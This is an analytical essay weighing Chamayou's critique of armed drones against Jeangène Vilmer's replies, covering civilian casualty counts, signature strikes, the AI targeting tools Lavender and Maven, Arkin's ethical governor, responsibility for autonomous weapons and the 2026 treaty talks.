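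Jeangène Vilmer is surely right that infantry with grenades were not a likely substitute for drones in Pakistan. He expects that without drones the Americans would have used missiles and bombs, or left the fighting to the Pakistani forces, who dropped 10,600 bombs on the tribal areas in two years. The Pakistani army's 2009 offensive in Swat killed nearly 2,000 people and displaced 3.4 million. Chamayou thinks the Americans might not have attacked at all, because the alternatives to drones would have killed more civilians than was politically acceptable.

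Neither can prove what would have happened. But Pakistan's air force dropped those bombs between 2008 and 2010, as the drone campaign was approaching its peak, so drones were adding to the Pakistani campaign rather than replacing it. Jeangène Vilmer offers no evidence that the army would have bombed more without drones.

### What casualty figures can settle

In June 2011 John Brennan, Barack Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that there had been practically no collateral deaths from drone strikes in the past year. According to a later New York Times report, which Chamayou quotes, officials arrived at such results by counting every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence proved him innocent after his death.

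Official and independent counts of civilian deaths have stayed far apart. In 2016 the American government estimated that 473 strikes outside its main war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed 64 to 116 civilians. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which worked from press reports and field research, put the number at 380 to 801. In Pakistan alone, it recorded 430 strikes between 2004 and early 2018, which killed 2,515 to 4,026 people, including 424 to 969 civilians. Even by the Bureau's count, most of the dead were not known to be civilians, but that is far from proof that each was a lawful target.

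Larry Lewis, a military analyst with access to classified records, came closer to making the comparison Chamayou demanded. He studied air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 and found that drone strikes were ten times as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. Data from one year of one war cannot establish a general rule, and the drone crews may have had harder targets. Still, his result is strong evidence against the assumption that better cameras automatically protect civilians.

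Counting civilian deaths by weapon can hide the role drones play in strikes by other aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reports that Air Force drones in Afghanistan rarely fired directly on civilians but often supplied the intelligence for attacks by other aircraft that killed them. Even an accurate count cannot establish whether a strike should have taken place.

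### Hitting and identifying

Brennan also claimed that drones allowed the United States to distinguish between a terrorist and a civilian better than any previous weapon had. Chamayou replies that a guillotine's blade is extremely precise, but its precision does not help a court tell the guilty from the innocent.

Jeangène Vilmer replies that a guillotine plays no part in the trial, whereas a drone carries the camera its crew uses to look for targets. If someone buries a bomb in a road, the crew can see this and strike the bomb before it kills anyone.

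This is a good answer for acts that a camera can show, but membership of an armed group is much harder to see. Chamayou points out that insurgents wear no uniform and that in a country like Yemen many civilians carry guns. The law lets soldiers attack a civilian only while he takes a direct part in hostilities. On a battlefield he reveals himself by shooting, but he can't do so where there are no troops to shoot at. Chamayou compares the drone to a powerful microscope that destroys the thing it is meant to observe. The comparison works for remote campaigns such as the one in Pakistan, in which analysts had to infer who was a combatant from how people lived. It works much less well where soldiers are fighting on the ground.

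### From watching to striking

In the chapter *Surveillance and Annihilation*, Chamayou describes how targets were chosen, starting with constant surveillance. A drone can stay in the air for 24 hours while its operators work in eight-hour shifts. Engineers were also developing arrays of small cameras to film a whole town at once, but the images from early versions were too blurred to follow individuals reliably.

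The military keeps the recordings so analysts can rewind them, for example to trace a car bomb back to where it set out. In 2009 alone, American drones recorded about 24 years of video. Nobody could watch it all, so the Pentagon acquired a modified version of the software that the sports broadcaster ESPN used to index its footage. The next aim was to attach intercepted phone calls and GPS positions to the video, so that one record would show who called whom, from where, and what they were doing at the time.

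Analysts use such records to map a person's habits and, from each call or visit, the person's contacts. This method is called pattern-of-life analysis. They also look for breaks in routine. If a busy bridge suddenly empties, for example, local people may know there is a bomb on it. Officials put some named suspects on a list for the president's approval. In a signature strike, they don't know the target's name, and a crew attacks because the person's behaviour matches a profile of militants. Chamayou believed that most strikes were of this kind by the time he wrote.

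Chamayou finds two faults in the method. First, counting a militant's contacts does not reveal the nature of those contacts, since his brother or grocer may phone him as often as a comrade does. The journalist Gareth Porter, whom Chamayou quotes, concluded that civilians would inevitably appear on charts of insurgent networks. Second, a profile can fit many activities, just as a pair of hands can cast the shadow of a dog. People in Washington joked that when the CIA saw three men doing jumping jacks, it thought it had found a training camp.

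The second fault is worse when militants are a small share of the population. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 men in a district are militants, and that a profile fits 90 per cent of them but also 5 per cent of the other men. It would flag 900 militants and 4,950 other men, so more than five in six of those flagged would not be militants. Extra evidence can improve these odds only if it does not rest on the same assumptions as the profile.

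### Three strikes

*Drone Theory* opens with an attack in which a drone crew misread more than three hours of continuous video. Chamayou dates it to 20 February 2010, which was still the date in Nevada, though it was already the morning of the 21st in Afghanistan. The official inquiry, led by Major General Timothy McHale, put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). McHale's report indicated that the Predator, unlike the helicopters, never fired. But he called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and found that they had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was harmless. He also faulted the command posts. General Stanley McChrystal reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

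Derek Gregory's *Under Afghan Skies (3)* (Geographical Imaginations), which reconstructs events from the inquiry file, shows how many people had doubts. When video analysts in Florida reported seeing children, the pilot passed this on as "possible" children and later as teenagers. The analysts also thought the vehicles were leaving the area, but that assessment never reached the ground commander. A military lawyer in Kandahar watched the same pictures and saw no hostile act or intent. The convoy was by then 12.8 kilometres from the American troops. Officers in Kandahar agreed to have the vehicles stopped and searched, but the ground commander did not know this and cleared the helicopters to attack.

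The camera did provide knowledge, as Jeangène Vilmer would expect, and some of those watching interpreted it correctly. But the crew expected to find Taliban and took even a dawn prayer as evidence that they had. Better training and communication might have saved the convoy.

American officials announced that they had killed an important Taliban leader in Afghanistan on 2 September 2010. According to Chamayou, the dead man was Zabet Amanullah, a civilian working on an election campaign, and nine other people died with him. Analysts had relied on SIM card data and graphs of contacts to identify the target. Special forces soldiers told the journalist Kate Clark that they had been "targeting the telephones", not tracking a name. A sharper camera would not have corrected the error, because it came from the telephone data.

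On 17 March 2011 an American drone strike hit a gathering of men at Datta Khel in Pakistan. Officials said the men's behaviour was consistent with that of militants linked to al-Qaeda. The men were holding a jirga, a traditional assembly, to settle a local dispute. Chamayou gives an estimate of 19 to 30 civilians killed. The strike took place during the year for which Brennan claimed practically no collateral deaths.

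Jeangène Vilmer calls Chamayou's arguments against signature strikes "excellent". He adds other cases, including a January 2010 attack on 17 men who were targeted because they were running and doing push-ups. He thinks these cases show that the CIA used a precise weapon imprecisely, as one can misuse a needle. The two men agree about this kind of targeting, but their dispute over weapon and policy remains.

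American forces were still making such mistakes a decade later. In Kabul on 29 August 2021 they killed three men and seven children, all civilians, as the U.S. Department of Defense (2021) acknowledged.

### Targeting by software

In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Abraham's *Lavender* relied on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. According to Responsible Statecraft, the software scored each resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Early in the war, officers received sweeping approval to use its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source, quoted by Longreads (2024), spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. A legal analysis for the Lieber Institute inferred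 from the reported error rate of ten per cent that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians.

The military disputes this account. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives soldiers may attack, and two Israeli academics call such tools only a preliminary step. No outsider has been able to inspect the system, but Sylvia (2025) concluded from the available evidence that the military was using AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it.

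If the officers' account is right, it closely supports Chamayou's analysis of suspicion. He had imagined officials deciding that someone's pattern of life made him 70 per cent likely to be a militant, and therefore a target. Even if such scores were perfectly accurate, three in ten of the people killed at that level would not be militants. Unlike a signature strike, Lavender rated people whose identities were known, but it still inferred their membership from data. The war in Gaza does not support Chamayou's claim that the drone creates the problem by abolishing combat, because the military still chose targets by profile when Israeli troops were fighting on the ground and crewed jets did much of the bombing.

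The United States has its own targeting software, Project Maven, which detects objects in drone video and combines it with other intelligence. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes its use during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, but the detection did not show who was inside. The ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, who lost an arm, said he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim.

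By 2026 the Americans were using Maven on a far larger scale. It supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus.

The monitoring group Airwars has compared the two years before Maven reached Somalia, in December 2017, with the two years after. Alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilian deaths from 25 to 79, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. Donald Trump had loosened the rules for strikes there shortly before, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to Maven. At the earlier death rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so most of the increase in deaths came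 from the greater number of strikes, but each strike also killed more civilians on average.

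## Autonomous weapons, responsibility and control of the state

Lavender and Maven suggest targets, but a person still approves each attack, however hastily, whereas an autonomous weapon can attack without approval. In 2013 the US Defense Department planned to gradually reduce human control over its drones. South Korea had sentry robots on its border with the North that could detect a person and take aim, but they fired only if a remote operator allowed it. In the last chapter of his book, Chamayou disputes the American roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument that armed robots could fight more ethically than soldiers.

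### The ethical governor

Arkin started from how people behave in war. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating non-combatants and fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. He argued that a robot feels no fear, rage or desire for revenge, that it can wait before firing because it doesn't have to protect its own life, and, above all, that engineers can program it to obey the laws of war.

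Arkin assigned that job to software called the ethical governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. When another program proposes to fire, the governor checks the proposal against the prohibitions in the laws of war and the orders for the mission. It allows the shot only if no prohibition applies and at least one order requires it. It then looks for the weapon and aiming point that would hit the target effectively with the least harm to civilians, and blocks the shot if even that harm would be excessive.

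Arkin and two colleagues tested the governor in simulation in 2009. They based one scenario on an incident in Afghanistan, where a Predator had filmed Taliban fighters gathered at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because the fighters were in a cemetery. But the programmers had supplied the information that the people were fighters and the place was a cemetery. Identifying them is harder than applying the rule, and a rule about cemeteries doesn't help if the machine mistakes a village assembly for a meeting of militants.

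### Human and humane

Chamayou begins his answer by distinguishing two meanings of "humanity". The word can refer to belonging to the human species or to acting humanely. If people can be inhumane, a machine might act more humanely than they do. Chamayou says that this idea only seems absurd, and he has almost no objection to it except when it is applied to killing.

This passage bears on one of Jeangène Vilmer's charges, that Chamayou exploits the French word *humain*, which means both "human" and "humane", to conclude that a weapon with nobody on board must be inhumane. Jeangène Vilmer replies that the driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris Métro are no less humane than the others, and that the bombers that attacked Hamburg in 1943 had human crews. The charge fits the earlier chapter on humanitarian weapons, where Chamayou asks how an unmanned machine could be the most humane way to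 kill, but not the last chapter, where he distinguishes the two meanings himself. He therefore needs other reasons for objecting to a robot that kills by the rules, and he offers two from the philosophy of law.

### Dignity, and a weapon that uses itself

Chamayou's first objection is that giving machines the right to kill would equate homicide with the destruction of a thing, which would be a radical denial of human dignity. He suggests that the law could ban such weapons in the name of humanity, using the word in a third sense, to mean humankind.

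It is hard to say exactly what the victim loses. An artillery shell does not recognise the people it kills either. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, warned in 2019 that the case against them should not rest on dignity alone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, makes a more specific version of the objection in *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026). It says that a person may authorise the use of the system, but no human conscience is involved at the moment of death.

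The objection to autonomous weapons is sound if it concerns the choice of target rather than the moment of killing. A gunner may be looking elsewhere when the shell lands, but has still chosen a target. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the user of an autonomous weapon activates it but cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. Someone can therefore die without anyone having judged that this person, or even this place, should be attacked. The objection also applies to landmines, as it should, but not to a system that only shoots down missiles.

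Chamayou's second objection is that the law of armed conflict regulates how combatants use weapons, and so assumes that a weapon is a thing and a combatant is a person. The law has no category for an autonomous robot, which would be a thing that uses itself.

Chamayou exaggerates here. The ICRC classes autonomous weapons, including mines, as weapons rather than combatants. The people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful, and they cannot delegate that judgement to a machine. The legal categories still apply, but they place a heavy burden on the user, who must make sure in advance that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as it is active. The ICRC concludes that this is possible only under strict limits on where, when and against what the weapon operates.

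### Who answers for a robot's crime?

Chamayou argues that if a robot killed a group of prisoners, a war crime would become an industrial accident, because each party could pass on the blame. The commander could say that he never ordered the killing and no longer controlled the machine. The state would be liable as the robot's owner, but could blame a manufacturing fault, and the manufacturer could blame the programmers. Punishing the robot itself would be as senseless as executing a pig for killing a child, as happened in Normandy in 1386. Since nobody pressed a button, the only person who directly triggered the killing would be the victim, by making the wrong movement, as with a landmine.

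Defenders of the robots reply that having no one to blame won't matter if the machines make crime impossible. Chamayou compares this to traffic law, where a state can fine speeding drivers or fit every car with a speed limiter. But if the limiter fails, a car still has a driver to blame. Kenneth Anderson, the jurist who defended "naked" self-defence, and his colleague Matthew Waxman accepted the trade-off. They warned in 2012 that too much devotion to individual criminal liability could block machines that would reduce harm to civilians.

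The philosopher Vincent Müller argued in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016) that these weapons do not take responsibility away from people and make it easier to hold them to account for war crimes. A robot can record what its sensors detected, which rule it applied and who sent it out, whereas soldiers forget and lie. Arkin's design also included a component that made an operator explicitly accept responsibility before a mission.

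The 2010 attack on the Afghan convoy partly supports Müller, because recordings helped investigators establish who had said what. But outsiders can use such records only if they can get them. Chamayou could print the crew's radio traffic because David Cloud, a Los Angeles Times reporter, had obtained it under freedom of information law. Officials had censored parts of it before releasing it.

The chain of excuses is also weaker than it looks, because the law of war makes a state responsible for what its armed forces do. The state owes the victims compensation, even if it may recover the money from a manufacturer. A commander who sends out a robot knowing that it cannot recognise surrender could plausibly be prosecuted too. The case is harder if everybody took reasonable care and the robot killed the prisoners anyway. There might then be compensation but no criminal to put on trial, whereas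 a soldier who shoots prisoners can be tried for murder. Müller can reply that fewer prisoners would die overall, but that would justify having no culprit only if the robots proved as reliable as Arkin hoped.

### One number, many deaths

Chamayou's more original argument is that automation gives some people more control, which the usual account of humans losing control to machines leaves out. Peter Singer, a writer on military robotics, described a four-star general who watched a Predator's video from his office for hours, then telephoned to order the strike and choose the bomb. Generals used such video to take over junior officers' decisions, although theorists had expected networked warfare to give those officers more freedom. Chamayou expects full automation to centralize command further.

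Chamayou relies on the computer scientist Noel Sharkey's point that a program cannot apply a rule until someone has specified its terms. For example, a program cannot follow the instruction "attack only legitimate targets" until someone defines a legitimate target. The law forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, but gives no unit for comparing the two. Someone in authority has to choose a value, and that one choice then determines the outcome of every later case.

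In a hypothetical case, commanders are considering five strikes, with estimated civilian deaths of 0, 4, 12, 25 and 35, and the software allows any strike with an estimate at or below a fixed limit.

| Limit per strike | Strikes allowed | Estimated civilian deaths |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 | 4 | 41 |

Tripling the limit doubles the number of strikes and multiplies the deaths by about ten. The software works correctly with either limit. Arkin's governor is more refined because it also weighs the importance of the target, but someone must set a number for that too.

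Chamayou's real example is "bugsplat", a program that estimated civilian deaths from planned air strikes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It estimated that 22 of the planned strikes would probably each kill more than 30 civilians, or more than 660 in all. General Tommy Franks reportedly told his staff to go ahead with all 22. Chamayou took the story second-hand from a Baltimore Sun column that quoted the journalist Allan Nairn, but the New York Times reported something very similar in July 2003. Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians, commanders proposed more than 50, and all were approved.

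In Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians was referred to a person, who could have refused it. An autonomous weapon would apply such a threshold without anyone reviewing the decision. Chamayou concludes that officials can calmly produce the worst atrocities by interpreting the law until it permits what they want, whereas Arkin attributes such atrocities to frightened or vengeful soldiers.

This argument is hard to reconcile with the one about responsibility. If a single choice at the top decides thousands of later attacks, whoever made it is easy to name, and a written limit is easier for a court or parliament to examine than the habits of a thousand soldiers. Chamayou can still say that this person may have broken no law.

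### Removable software and obedient machines

Chamayou calls it an abuse of language to speak of building the law into a weapon, because engineers can only put rules into a program that someone can later rewrite or uninstall. Even a perfect governor would therefore be optional, and the armed robot would remain without it. He compares the ethical software to a key ring that comes free with a car, and accuses Arkin of making killer robots acceptable by promising virtuous ones. He is right that the software can be changed or removed. It is less certain that the promise matters much to armies, which have other reasons for wanting autonomy. One is jamming, which in Ukraine cuts the radio link between drones and their pilots.

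Chamayou fears that robots will never disobey, the opposite of what science fiction has taught people to fear. He retells a story from the Paris uprising of July 1830, in which the duke of Angoulême orders the National Guard to fire on the insurgents. When the Guard refuses, he orders the regular troops to fire on the Guard. When the troops refuse too, he orders someone to fire on them, but nobody is left to do it.

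Arkin had already argued that a robot could refuse an order that its ethical governor found unlawful. Chamayou replies that soldiers in such cases refuse because of what the order means politically rather than to enforce the law of war, and a governor does not check for political meaning.

Chamayou also discusses the refusal of Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer in the First World War who had an enemy in his sights as the man lit a cigarette. Lussu told his companion that fighting was one thing but killing a man like this was murder, and that he would not shoot. His companion refused too. The law allowed the shot, so a governor programmed to enforce the law would have allowed it as well. Chamayou thinks Lussu was asking himself what he would become if he fired, and that by turning to his companion he began to turn a private scruple into a shared one.

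Soldiers can show more mercy than the law requires, but Arkin's survey is a reminder that many show less. Their refusal to obey orders is also an unreliable check. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters, and the government found others who would. But it had to look for them, and it could not be sure of finding enough. A ruler with an army of robots would not face that uncertainty. One must therefore weigh Arkin's hope of fewer crimes by individual soldiers against the risk of larger crimes that no soldier can obstruct.

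### The citizen's stake in war

The fear of obedient machines completes an argument that Chamayou begins at the start of the fifth part. Thomas Hobbes justified the state as an exchange in which the sovereign protects his subjects and they obey him. In war, however, the subjects must protect the sovereign with their lives. Anyone who justifies the state by the protection it provides must then explain why it may sacrifice the lives it was founded to preserve. Hegel thought no theory based on security could explain this, because sacrificing people does not make them secure.

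Immanuel Kant drew a democratic conclusion from the same difficulty. A king who treats his subjects like livestock may send them to war as he would go hunting. But citizens must consent to a war, because they are the ones who will die in it. Kant also expected them to be cautious, since they would bear its burdens themselves. Chamayou sees in this a special kind of citizenship, in which people have a right to a say because their lives are at risk.

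Armed drones appear to resolve Hobbes's difficulty, because the state can wage war without sacrificing anyone on its own side. They also remove the basis of Kant's check. Chamayou finds a precedent in the British Empire, which used Indian soldiers to spare British ones. In 1902 the economist J. A. Hobson warned that this would make wars more frequent and more barbarous. Borrowing a term from the political scientist Jonathan Caverley, Chamayou calls the result "democratic militarism", in which voters who bear little of a war's burden have little reason to oppose it. A weapon's ethical reputation makes war even easier to choose, so one that kills fewer civilians per strike may kill more in total if governments use it more often.

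Chamayou also argues that a government that replaces soldiers with machines loses one reason to care whether its poorer citizens are healthy and educated. States that needed mass armies had to make concessions to the people who served in them, and the welfare state arose partly from these concessions. In the United States, pensions for Civil War soldiers were forerunners of later social programmes.

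The frontispiece of Hobbes's *Leviathan* shows a giant king whose body is made up of tiny people. Chamayou reads it as a reminder that rulers depend on their subjects' bodies, which the subjects can withdraw. He pairs it with a 1924 magazine drawing of a radio-controlled robot policeman armed with rotating clubs and tear gas. A state with such a force would no longer need its subjects' cooperation to use violence against them.

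### Do safe wars start more easily?

Experiments support Kant's idea about voters. Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky (2011) asked Americans about hypothetical wars and found that support fell, because of self-interest, when the army would use conscripts. This is close to the evidence Chamayou needs, although the surveys measured approval of a war rather than the decision to start one.

Seung-Whan Choi and Patrick James (2003) compared countries over time and found that those with conscript armies got into more military disputes than those with volunteer armies. Their finding shows that putting citizens at risk doesn't guarantee peace, as Chamayou concedes when he recalls the slaughter of the First World War. It doesn't refute Kant, because countries in dangerous regions may simply be more likely to conscript.

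Libya in 2011 is a more direct example. American law requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorises them. Barack Obama continued the air campaign past that limit without authorisation. Harold Koh of the State Department told the Senate that the operation did not amount to "hostilities", partly because it involved no ground troops and no American casualties. The administration was using the safety of American forces as a reason not to ask Congress. Yet crewed jets did much of the bombing, as they had over Kosovo, so the evidence supports a claim about low-risk war in general better than one about drones.

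Müller argues that autonomous weapons would probably not make war more likely, especially compared with existing remotely controlled weapons. He is right about the risk to soldiers, which autonomy would barely reduce because a Reaper's crew is already safe. But Reapers still need many people on the ground, any of whom may object, resign or talk to a reporter. Autonomy would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a government needs, so it matters more to Chamayou's argument about obedience than to his argument about casualties.

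### The negotiations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The draft they considered in 2026 would ban the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would also require human judgement and control, and that people be able to trace and explain how the systems work, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). If states complied, these requirements would provide much of the evidence on which Müller's argument depends.

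The draft contains no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC wants to add one, and to limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. Its main reason for the ban is that a machine may fail to recognise civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and kill them unlawfully. The ban would also meet Chamayou's objection about dignity.

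On 21 November 2026 the convention's member states agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed treaty negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also accused the United States of blocking stronger language, according to ABC News.

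Several of Chamayou's concerns are now common in this debate, but this doesn't prove that he influenced it. Human Rights Watch had already warned in *Losing Humanity* (2012), which he cites, that dictators could use emotionless robots against their own people without fear of mutiny. Negotiators mainly consider whether weapons can comply with the law of war, which doesn't address this danger well because a government could turn its robots on a crowd when there is no war. The ICRC does warn that police forces could acquire autonomous weapons built for use against people, and says that using them would probably violate human rights law.
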